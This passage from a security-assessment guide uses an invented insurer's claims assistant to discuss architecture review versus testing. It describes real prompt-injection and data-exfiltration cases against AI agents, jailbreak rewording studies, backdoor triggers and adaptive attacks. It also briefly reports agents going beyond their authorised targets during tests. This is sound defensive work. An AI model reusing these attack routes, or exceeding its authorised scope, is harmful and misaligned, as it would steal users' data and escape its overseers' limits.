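Customers may be unable to see such a request. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers, a crafted e-mail caused OpenAI's research agent to send data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in logs from the user's browser or the customer's own machines. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests.

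Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes a case from September 2026 that closely resembles the claims assistant. Text that outsiders entered in a public web form went into a company's customer records, where an AI agent later read it. The agent could then leak other records through domain name lookups, which Salesforce's list of trusted addresses failed to stop. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. In a diagram of this system, the important arrow runs from the public form to the customer records, because it shows that strangers can write to a store that the company thinks of as its own.

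The case also points to a possible gap in the insurer's controls. The insurer blocked outbound connections except to a short list of destinations, but if its machines can still look up any domain name, data could leave the same way.

### Ordinary software flaws around the model

Microsoft's red team examined a product that used AI to process video. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could upload a crafted file to make the service send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources.

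This attack did not depend on the model's behaviour, so no test score for the model would have changed. An inventory with version numbers reveals the old program. The diagram shows why it matters, since the program receives files from the public and connects to the internal network. The insurer's software for extracting text from PDFs is in a similar position.

Encryption can also give false reassurance. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which eavesdroppers used token lengths to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The fault was in the transmission, not the model. An assessor who had checked the connection and correctly written "encrypted" next to the arrow would still have missed the leak.

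TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent an e-mail containing disguised code to Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's mailbox. Manus warned the user that the e-mail was malicious, but only after the code had run on its servers. Manus would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised malicious e-mails. An ordinary data-flow diagram would not have shown the fault either, because it does not show the order of events. An assessor would have needed a trace or a sequence diagram. The flaw has since been patched.

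### Leaks created by added components

A component added for protection can disclose information that the model does not contain. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) examines filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. If such a filter blocks a piece of text, an observer learns that the text was in the data. An attacker can therefore test guesses and build up a long secret piece by piece.

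To measure this, the researchers simulated a filter and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to its list of forbidden text. Although they did not train the models on the keys, they recovered about 90% of them, using between 338,000 and 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model. The success rate was 90.3% with a model of 125 million parameters and 89.8% with one more than 20 times larger. Such similar rates would be expected if the leak comes from the filter and the model only provides a way of querying it.

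A privacy test of those models alone could not have found the keys, because the models had never received them. The diagram would need an arrow from the protected data to the filter and another from the filter to the user. The second arrow is easy to overlook because it carries only "blocked" or "not blocked". The attack on the keys was a simulation, and the number of queries it needed would stand out on many real services. However, Debenedetti and colleagues also used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a real programming assistant, to infer that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

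"Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems" reports that removing duplicates from training data, which developers do partly to protect privacy, can invalidate a mathematical guarantee of privacy that would hold for the model alone. This can happen because whether one person's record is kept can depend on whether somebody else's is present.

The insurer's output filter looks for bank details in replies. If it compared each reply with the account numbers in the policy database, a stranger could get the assistant to repeat a number and see whether the reply arrived. A missing reply would suggest that the number belonged to a customer. A filter that blocked any number in the format of an account number would avoid this leak.

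TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a leak through a different kind of protective component. OpenAI ran each account's code in a separate container without direct internet access. The containers still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service. Check Point Research found that a container could attach notes to items in that service, and containers from other accounts could read those notes. In its demonstration, data from a victim's Gmail account reached the attacker's session this way. OpenAI has since closed the route.

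A diagram would probably have shown one arrow from the package service to each container, labelled "software packages". The fault was in the flow from the containers back to the service. This is a good reason to follow the old rule of drawing each direction separately and to check for write permissions even where everybody expects only downloads.

### Parts that are safe separately

Reading a calendar and opening a window at the owner's request are each harmless, but *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that Google's Gemini assistants combined them dangerously. An attacker sent a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. The user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, and after the user's next message the assistant opened the windows in the apartment.

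Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services, and kept each agent's working text private. Only an orchestrator, which was also a language model, could start another agent. But the calendar agent's output went to the orchestrator, and that output included the title a stranger had written. A diagram that recorded who could influence each data flow would show that anyone could influence this one, and that the orchestrator receiving it could start the agent that controls the user's home.

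Tested alone, the calendar agent would have reported events accurately, and the home agent would have done as the orchestrator asked. Tests of the orchestrator's model could have measured how often it followed instructions in event titles, but would not have shown that following them could open a window.

Google responded by requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. It called the techniques theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

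Tool servers are programs that let an AI assistant use services such as a file system. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes another case, in which two of Anthropic's tool servers were more dangerous together. One worked with Git, a program for tracking versions of files, and the other could write files. An attacker who could influence the text an assistant read could use both servers to run code on the user's computer.

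However, the Git server was unsafe even by itself. Its owner could restrict it to one folder of code, but the server never checked requests against that setting, and it could also delete files. So this is only partly a case of safe components becoming unsafe when combined. Architecture reviewers would have asked what the two servers could do together, but they would probably have assumed the folder restriction worked, because it was in both the documentation and the configuration. Cyata read the code and found that the check was missing.

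Anthropic marked Cyata's first report, in June 2025, as merely informative. It reopened the matter after a second report showed that the flaws allowed code execution, and published fixes in December. The second report also contained a new flaw in the Git server, so it's unclear whether the code execution finding was what changed Anthropic's assessment.

### Who found the faults, and when

The main weakness of this evidence is hindsight, because all these faults are easy to point to on a diagram once somebody has explained them. It therefore helps to know how people found them. The last row of the table describes an audit of Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant.

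| Fault | Who found it | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow account linking | Outside researcher | Study of how two products work together | After release |
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Attack research, including a study of the approved addresses | After release |
| Outdated video program | Microsoft's own red team | Scanning the service, then a crafted file | Not stated |
| Keys disclosed by a filter | Researchers | Simulated system | Not applicable |
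| ChatGPT package service | Outside researchers | Attack research | After release |
| Gemini invitations | Outside researchers | Attacks organised in a structured risk assessment | After release |
| Git tool server | Outside researcher | Reading the code | After release |
| Comet browser | Auditors hired by the developer | Threat model, then attacks | Before launch |

The Comet audit is the only clear example in which a threat model led to the discovery of a fault before launch. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity, the browser's developer, hired the security company to audit it. The auditors divided the system into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and looked at each tool the assistant could use. Trail of Bits explains in a related article, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces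 old vulnerabilities* (2026), that it takes this approach because every tool moves data between trust zones, often along a path that nobody intended.

The diagram suggested that a web page could direct the assistant to take private data from a website where the user was logged in and send it elsewhere. The auditors used the threat model to identify where to attack, then confirmed the risk with working attacks built on four techniques. Each attack sent the user's Gmail messages to a server the auditors controlled after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Neither the audit report nor Perplexity compares this result with testing done without a threat model.

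Comet was still vulnerable to injection after the pre-launch audit. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes another injection flaw in the browser, which researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, discovered. According to Tom's Hardware, Brave reported the flaw a month after Comet's debut, and the attack could take over a user's Perplexity account through a Reddit post. This attack also began with a request to summarise a page. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped close gaps before launch, which may well be true of the attacks the auditors demonstrated, but the underlying weakness remained because the model still received web pages and the user's instructions together.

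The table is not a fair sample of what reviews achieve. Researchers have good reasons to publish a successful attack on a famous product, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Reviews probably prevent more than the table suggests, because a company that finds and fixes a fault at the design stage seldom announces it. But companies may also have reviewed several of the products in the table before release and missed the faults, without outsiders knowing.

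Saying that a review could have found a fault also shows little if the review would have flagged nearly everything. If an assessor had marked as dangerous all 14 of the insurer's flows that a stranger could have influenced, those would have included whichever one a fraudster later used. None of these cases comes from a fair trial, which would give assessors the documents from before an attack, mix in systems without known faults, and count both the faults they found and the false alarms.

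The ReLeak example relies less on hindsight than the others. A report published in June 2025 described how a trusted Microsoft service had carried stolen data out of Copilot. A reviewer who had read it could reasonably have looked for other services that fetch outside addresses, and Cato's researchers found three more ways out, so the pattern was specific enough to guide a search. Microsoft knew the pattern but had not closed all the paths, and it is unclear from these accounts whether it had searched for them.

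### Measured comparisons

Two studies provide quantitative evidence, but both compare one kind of test with another. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, alone and inside an agent system. They took 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly and had another model reword each one up to four times. The reworded requests succeeded in 15 of the 38 cases (39%).

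The researchers then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the workflow of a six-agent sales-analysis system. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on where the prompts were inserted. It averaged 57% when the prompt appeared as a user's message and 40% when it appeared as a tool's result. The model was the same throughout, so the surrounding text and tools strongly affected its behavior.

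The 15 prompts had all worked on the model alone, so the 57% is a drop from 100%. Comparing it with the 39% therefore does not show that the agent system was weaker. Some attacks that worked on the model failed inside the system, which supports the warning by Microsoft's red team that results for a bare model may not carry over in either direction.

Wicaksono and colleagues also report "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, meaning requests that failed against the model alone but succeeded inside the system. The comparison was uneven because the attacker had up to five rounds at each of 29 points in the system, or as many as 145 tries per request, but only four tries against the model alone. The extra tries could account for some of these successes. The researchers also measured harmful text rather than lost money or records, so their results cannot show which method would have found the worst consequences.

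*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, across 120 attack scenarios in each of seven areas of risk, vulnerabilities clustered more by architecture than by choice of model. Governance risks dominated in systems with one agent, while privacy and behaviour problems were worse in systems with several. If this pattern holds more widely, a company cannot solve most of its problems by buying a better model. However, the study is evidence for testing whole systems, because the researchers found the pattern by attacking systems with only a basic description of each and did not ask anyone to predict the results from a diagram.

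Together, these studies are good evidence that testing the model alone is not enough. No one has yet measured whether an architecture review would have found the same problems, more of them or fewer.

### What review cannot find

An architecture diagram doesn't show failure rates. If 2% of injection attempts against the insurer's system succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. If 0.02% succeed, the chance is 2%. The diagram is the same in both cases, but the higher rate calls for action this week, while the lower one could reasonably wait for the next release. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend automated testing at scale partly because it can estimate how likely a failure is.

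Scores in structured risk assessments can obscure this gap. Nassi and colleagues rate the likelihood of each attack on Gemini as the average of six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. Most of their attacks score 2.5 out of 3, which counts as "very likely". No factor measures how often the model follows the planted instruction. The rating describes how easy the attack is to attempt, so the finding that 73% of the threats carry high to critical risk does not depend on any measured success rate.

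Review is also bad at predicting which inputs a model handles poorly. Microsoft's red team tested a model that usually refused requests for illegal content in text but often complied when the same kind of request was written on a picture. A diagram would show text and pictures as two arrows into the same box, with no sign that one is riskier. The insurer's diagram doesn't even separate them, because flow 1 covers the e-mail and all its attachments. Only testing would show whether a photographed invoice is riskier than a typed one.

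Model testing can also correct mistakes that an architecture review would make. The red team found that a model with safety training only in English refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A cautious reviewer would probably have expected it to do worse and spent money on a less serious problem.

One of the attacks in the Comet audit contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and the attack stopped working. No one could have predicted this from the architecture. Testing could also have missed the vulnerability, because a tester who happened to spell correctly would have recorded a safe result.

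Architecture review also can't detect a hidden backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret trigger has the same position, arrows and permissions on the diagram as a sound one. Model testing is more likely to find the backdoor, but often only slightly. If the trigger were one particular six-digit policy number, a tester who tried 3,000 different numbers would have a 0.3% chance of hitting it. Review can still limit the damage by leading to controls such as a cap on refunds, which works the same way whatever caused the model to request them.

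Analysts also list only the behaviour they can imagine. Analysts checking the connections in the Anthropic evaluations would not have predicted that one model would carry on after identifying its target as real. Review also misses more ordinary mistakes. For example, the insurer's diagram shows that replies reach customers, but not whether the deadlines in them are correct.

A diagram also leaves out whatever its author does not know about. Checking it against the running system helps, but each check covers only the parts somebody thought to include. The Teams service in EchoLeak belonged to another product, so a person diagramming Copilot would have had little reason to ask what it did with a web address, even though the service was neither secret nor broken.

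The insurer's diagram has a gap of this kind. Flow 13 takes larger refunds and unusual e-mails from the action handler directly to "staff". Clerks read the text in a program that is missing from all 19 flows, and nobody has checked whether that program loads pictures from the internet.

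## Testing the assembled system against its threat model

The invented insurer can check the clerks' e-mail program with a single message. A tester puts a picture on a web server that the insurer controls, then sends the claims address an e-mail that links to the picture. The e-mail is written in a language for which the assistant passes messages to clerks. If the server receives a request when a clerk opens the message, the program loads pictures from the internet, and an attacker could use it to extract data. One run is nearly enough because the program treats every such message the same way. Tests that involve a language model need more planning because its responses to such messages vary.

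### Turning a threat record into a test

The record for hidden refund instructions ends with a short test description. Before running the test, testers need to know which set-up to use, what the attacker can see, what counts as success for the attacker and when to stop. Most of this comes from the record's other fields. The insurer has limited refunds to €5,000 a day but has not yet built the check at the payment service.

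| Part of the test | Fields it comes from | Entry for the refund threat (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Preconditions, existing controls, assumptions | Pinned model version; current prompt, orchestrator and settings; the same permissions as the live system |
| Attacker's access | Access, knowledge | Outside e-mail addresses; testers see the replies but not the prompt or log, and can practise on the same model at its host |
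| Success condition | Action, consequence | The dummy payment service accepts an order that matches no open claim |
| Number of runs | Ability to adapt and retry, residual risk | 300 prepared e-mails, then five days of attempts that testers revise after each failure |
| Ordinary cases | Purpose, from the environment record | 100 valid small claims, which should still lead to refunds |

The success condition for an attack should be an event in the system, such as a refund order, because the model's wording is poor evidence of what happened. The assistant could tell a customer that a refund is on its way without ordering one, or politely refuse while ordering the payment in the same output. The tests should also include ordinary refund requests, because otherwise an assistant that never paid anyone would get a perfect result.

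Testers can also base a test on a real incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation prompted by the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another firm's systems during a test. The evaluation measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it is unclear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. The number of runs also matters, since finding no violations in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

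### Component, copy and live system

Testers can run a component test thousands of times at little cost. For the refund threat, they could connect the AI component to a stand-in for the payment service and count how often hidden text leads to a refund request. They could also give the PDF software a file with hidden text and inspect the output. Such tests help locate a fault and compare two versions of a prompt, but they can't show whether the insurer would lose money.

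To let an attack run to the end, the testers need a copy of the whole system, with invented customers, a dummy payment service and a mail server that holds every reply. They should first repeat the outbound connection test on the copy, since Anthropic's models reached real companies from an environment that everyone believed was closed.

A test copy can make a system look safer than it is. A new copy has an empty memory and few past claims, so a fraudster's old e-mail is unlikely to reappear in a later prompt. The copy may also handle only 50 e-mails a day, so a filter that times out under the live load of 10,000 would always finish in time. Other differences make the system look more dangerous. Testers will find attacks that would fail in the live system if the developers gave the copy's orchestrator an administrator's account to save time, or if the dummy payment service accepts orders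 that the real one would reject.

The team can reduce these errors by listing every difference between the copy and the live system and stating which way each could change the result. It can export the permissions and settings of both and compare them automatically. Past claims are harder to reproduce because real ones contain health and bank details. The testers could plant invented e-mails in the copy's past claims and memory, then check a trace to confirm that the orchestrator retrieves them.

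Only live use shows how the system handles the real mix of e-mails and how clerks behave on a busy afternoon. The insurer can also run limited tests on the live system. It could open a few policies in the names of its own staff, send claims for €1 and reverse the payments. Trying to extract another customer's records would be unacceptable, even as a test.

Records of live use also have gaps. A month without a known fraudulent refund may mean that the controls work, that nobody attempted fraud, or that nobody noticed it. Letters with wrong information about deadlines will go uncounted unless someone checks a sample of replies.

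### How the surrounding software changes a score

A harness is the software that passes a task to a model and carries out its answers, much as an orchestrator does. It can change a test result a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026 its developer, ARC Prize, published results for one model in two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

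In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's own method for shortening long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but that difference explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter at the lowest setting therefore scored far higher than the Standard harness at the highest, and it cost less.

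OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier that summer. According to OpenAI, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level of one game, whereas Sol solved all six in OpenAI's harness.

Scores that lack this information are easy to misread. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

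ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own features. The claims assistant uses neither, and its orchestrator has its own rules for memory and long e-mails. If the orchestrator shortened a long prompt by dropping the beginning, it might drop the insurer's instructions too. A supplier's score can help the insurer choose a model, but the insurer has to test its own assembled system. The games measured problem-solving, so the gap between Astra's two scores can't be used to estimate how often an injection would succeed.

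### Two programmes that tested applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that organisations were already using or planned to use. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required an outside firm to test the application and not only the model inside it. Many testers needed 50 to 100 hours of work, including the organisation's own staff time, spread over two to four weeks.

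Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Four cases lacked detailed traces from inside the application, and in three, results were hard to repeat because the same input produced different responses. In at least two cases, the organisation gave the testers access to a staging environment, a copy like the one described above.

The report recommends testing intermediate steps as well as the final output. Changi General Hospital used an application to summarise medical reports and recommend when patients should return for checks. The testing firm Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answer. It also checked the facts the model extracted from the reports, then put those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree. If the recommendation is wrong, these two extra tests show whether the model misread the report or misapplied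 the guideline. The insurer can do the same by checking what the PDF software extracted, what the model requested and what the payment service accepted.

The pilot is weaker evidence about attacks. Its chart of risks shows 15 use cases for inaccurate output and only three for security. A person checked the work in 12 of the 17 applications, and only three applications used a model to direct a series of actions, so few resembled the claims assistant. The organisers also chose not to see the test results, so their report can describe how people tested the applications, but not how many failed or whether anyone fixed them. A successor began in July 2025, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as ongoing.

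*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a NIST pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The three tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red teaming (people tried to make the applications break their rules) and field testing (people used them for an assigned task). Experts then annotated 508 dialogues, and the human testers completed questionnaires.

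The report gives example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). The rows are not comparable because each covers a different application and task.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts produced the lowest risk score for two of the applications and the highest for the meal planner. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three explanations for the meal planner's high score: users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, including one that asked for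 hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

NIST calls the fixed-prompt stage "model testing", but it sent those prompts to the whole application. The differences between the columns therefore come from who asked the questions, how they asked and who judged the answers. They don't measure the gap between a model and the system built on it.

The field tests also differed from live use. Greenberg and colleagues had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers for the three applications, although NIST had originally thought field testing might involve several thousand people. The dialogues were also hard to judge. In the uncalibrated annotations in NIST (2025), experts asked whether an application had broken a rule answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. A violation would be much easier to identify if it produced a payment order with no matching claim.

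Neither programme offers a ready-made test for the insurer, and NIST has moved towards helping organisations design their own. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals. In September, NIST added a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

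Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases, about as many as the insurer's 300 prepared e-mails. Suppose none of the 300 leads to a wrongful refund order. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below about 1%. For any test in which no attack succeeds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

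At a success rate of 1%, five attempts a day, or 1,825 a year, would produce about 18 successes and cost up to €9,000. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one success a year, the insurer would need about 5,500 runs without a successful attack. If one e-mail out of 300 succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 29 successes a year.

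Catching rare failures with high confidence takes more runs than people tend to expect. A failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses takes about 92,000 prompts to catch with 99.99% confidence. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, which would catch the failure only 63% of the time. The correct figure strengthens his conclusion that testing by sheer volume is impractical.

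The attempts also need to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten different e-mails and sent each one 30 times. If each wording either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the 300 attempts amount to only about ten independent tests. Even if all ten attacks fail, that result is compatible with a success rate of about 26% among attacks of that kind. Testers learn more by writing many different e-mails and sending each a few times.

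### Attackers who adapt

The 1% limit applies to independent attempts that resemble those in the test. A fraudster's attempts are not independent, because the fraudster can revise an e-mail after each refusal and resend one that works. The success rate can then rise from near zero to a high level in a day.

In the invented test, all 300 prepared e-mails fail. During the five days of revised attempts, the 61st attempt produces a refund order. The testers send that e-mail another 50 times, and 20 of those runs (40%) also produce orders. A fraudster making five attempts a day could find the same wording on the 13th day. Sending five copies a day after that would bring in about 730 refunds a year, worth up to €365,000, compared with 18 under the earlier estimate. The daily limit might not help much, because two extra refunds a day could easily stay below it.

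Testing more prepared e-mails would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to this fraudster. Published defences have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

For this kind of test, Mohiuddin proposes measuring how long testers take to get past the defences. The result should also state how many people took part, what they knew and how many attempts they made. "Two testers who could not see the prompt succeeded on the 61st attempt" is more informative than "one success in 361". If the testers had failed, the insurer would know only that these two people had not got past the defences in five days. Giving testers the prompt and the list of controls makes the test harder for the system to pass, and is a reasonable substitute for the months a patient fraudster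 could spend probing it.

### From a failed test to a changed design

When a test attack succeeds, the team traces it through the logs to find the points where a change would have stopped it. In the refund case, these points match the three preconditions in the threat record, and the insurer starts with the planned check at the payment service.

| Failed test (invented) | Design change | Retest |
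|---|---|---|
| An e-mail produces a refund order with no matching claim | Fewer permissions: the payment service accepts only orders that match an open claim and the policyholder's account | Send mismatched orders directly to the payment service; repeat the successful e-mail 50 times; let testers look for a way around the check |
| The clerks' program loads the tester's picture | No outbound channel: the program no longer loads anything from the internet | Send the same e-mail again; try other file types and links |
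| A genuine claimant's hidden text inflates the refund on an open claim | An approval step: a clerk sees the invoice and approves every refund above €200 | Mix 20 inflated invoices with ordinary ones and count how many the clerks approve |

When the testers retest the payment service, they know about the new check, so they take out a policy, open a real claim and request too large a refund. The insurer expected this attack when it wrote the threat record, and the retest shows that it works. The insurer also needs staff to approve refunds above €200. If there are 150 a day and each takes three minutes, a clerk will spend seven and a half hours a day on them. Inflated refunds of €200 or less will still go through, so the risk owner has to accept them or lower the threshold.

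If testers send the successful e-mail 50 times after the repair, the model's output will probably still request a refund in about 40% of runs, because the model hasn't changed, but the payment service should reject every request. A team that measured only the model would conclude that the repair had failed.

The payment check is ordinary software, so the testers can examine it with a few chosen cases. These should include a closed claim, another person's bank account and two simultaneous orders for the same claim. When a change acts through the model, as a new prompt does, a clean retest is weaker evidence that it worked. If two of 300 e-mails had succeeded before the change, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the next 300 would succeed even if the change had no effect. The team should resend the successful e-mails many times, then let the testers revise them.

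All retests should include the 100 valid claims, because a payment check that stops some fraud can also block a refund to a policyholder who has changed banks.

Changing the design is usually better than retraining when a simple rule can separate permitted actions from forbidden ones and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose retraining reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 1% to 0.1%. At five attempts a day, the average wait for a success would grow from 20 days to 200, and a fraudster could shorten it by adapting the attack. A working payment check would reject every order for a nonexistent claim. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the team would have to repeat every test that involves the model. The insurer couldn't retrain the hosted model by itself, but it could report the attack to the host, reword its prompt or choose another version.

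Some failures leave little choice but to improve the model or take the task away from it. The orchestrator can prevent some wrong claims deadlines by calculating the deadline from the policy record and inserting it in the reply. But if a customer describes a leak that began in March and flooded the kitchen in May, the system still has to work out which date counts, and no permission setting will help with that. The insurer can send such cases to a clerk while it tries a better model or further training, until a fresh sample of replies shows that the answers are reliable.

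## Deciding whether an assessment is adequate and when to repeat it

The insurer in the invented example now has a diagram, threat records, a ranking and test results. Suppose the operations director, who took no part in the assessment, has one afternoon to read them and decide whether the claims assistant may run. She can't repeat the assessment, but she can look for details that people would struggle to write down without having done it.

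### Checks for accepting or rejecting an assessment

| Check | Signs of a pass | Signs of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram matches the running system | Dated comparisons with the code, permissions, settings and traces, including the differences they exposed | A drawing copied from a design document, or a comparison that found no differences and doesn't describe its method |
| Every boundary crossing has a recorded threat or a reason for none | Records that give flow numbers, and reasons that somebody else can check | A list of "AI risks" that would suit any company |
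| Somebody has verified the assumptions | Evidence and a date for each, or the word "unverified" and the name of whoever accepts that | "The supplier is certified" |
| High-ranked threats have tests and owners | A test that could have failed, its result, and a named person who can order a change | "Annual penetration test", owned by "IT security" |
| Someone with authority has accepted the residual risk | A signature beneath a sum of money or a described harm | The word "low", or only the developer's signature |
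| The threat model covers accidents and harm to outsiders | Some records with no attacker | A hacker in every record |

The boundary check is easy to apply because the flows are numbered. For flow 15, the payment confirmation, the assessor might record that there is no threat because the flow contains only an order number and a status code, neither of which reaches the prompt. The director can ask for the trace that confirms this. "Internal system" would be a bad reason because it gives her nothing to check.

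Applied strictly, however, the check would pass an assessment that ignored flow 6, which retrieves strangers' old e-mails from the store of past claims without crossing any boundary. It's safer to include every flow that an outsider could have influenced, which means 16 of the 19 flows with the memory added. The insurer doesn't need 16 documents, because one record can cover several flows on the same attack path.

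The director should also pick some entries at random herself and ask for the evidence. If a fifth of the 111 STRIDE pairings have no real evidence behind them, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one in 20 lacks real evidence, the chance is roughly 40%. Finding no gaps in the sample is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness, but weak evidence against an isolated gap.

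A signature counts as acceptance only if the signer could have refused. The head of claims payments controls the refund budget, so they can accept a loss of up to €5,000 a day. Nobody at the insurer can accept the risk of leaking customers' injury details in the same way, because the customers would bear much of the harm and have not agreed to it. The insurer needs someone more senior to sign for that risk, and legal advice on whether it may accept it at all.

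A system that fails a check can still be approved in part. If the test of the payment service is missing, the director could approve the assistant for writing replies and keep the refund tool switched off until she has the result.

### What official texts require

The EU's AI Act is the only main official text on this subject that creates legal duties, and those for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. They apply mainly to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can also be a provider.

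The provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The documentation must describe the architecture, including how software components "build on or feed into each other", and how the system interacts with external hardware and software. It must also cover any pre-trained systems from third parties, human oversight, cybersecurity measures, and relevant changes over the system's life. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports.

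A data-flow diagram with a table of flows would supply much of the architecture description that Annex IV requires. But a provider could meet the wording without drawing a trust boundary or listing what the orchestrator's account can do. The entry for security is just "cybersecurity measures put in place". An assessor should therefore not treat a complete Annex IV file as a threat model.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU's product-safety laws. The stated reasons are delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities. In general, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes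 significantly afterwards. This could give owners a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system safer. The insurer should get a lawyer's written opinion on whether the claims assistant is high-risk, and file it with the assessment.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, covers threat modelling more directly. It is a European standard, so companies have to follow it only where a law or contract requires them to. Within the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The insurer is both a "developer", because it built the orchestrator, and a "system operator", because it runs the assistant. These provisions matter most for an architecture review:

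- Developers and operators shall analyse threats and manage the security risks to their systems. Threat modelling should include regular reviews (5.1.3-1).
- They shall carry out threat modelling for risks that arise when somebody adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life (5.1.3-1.1).
- They shall keep an inventory of their assets, including how these connect to and depend on each other (5.2.1-1).
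- They shall give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions (5.1.2-6).
- If human oversight is a control, they shall verify the technical measures that support it (5.1.4-3).

So a conforming company could skip its yearly review but would have to review again after changing a setting. That priority is sensible, but the standard is inconsistent, because it defines threat modelling as covering only the design and development phases.

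The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference. All three concern training data, and the insurer trains no models. The standard mentions prompt injection, the main threat to the claims assistant, in its introduction but not among these examples. ETSI presents them only as examples, but a team that used them as its checklist would miss that threat. The standard also doesn't require a data-flow diagram, and the inventory of connected assets is the nearest equivalent.

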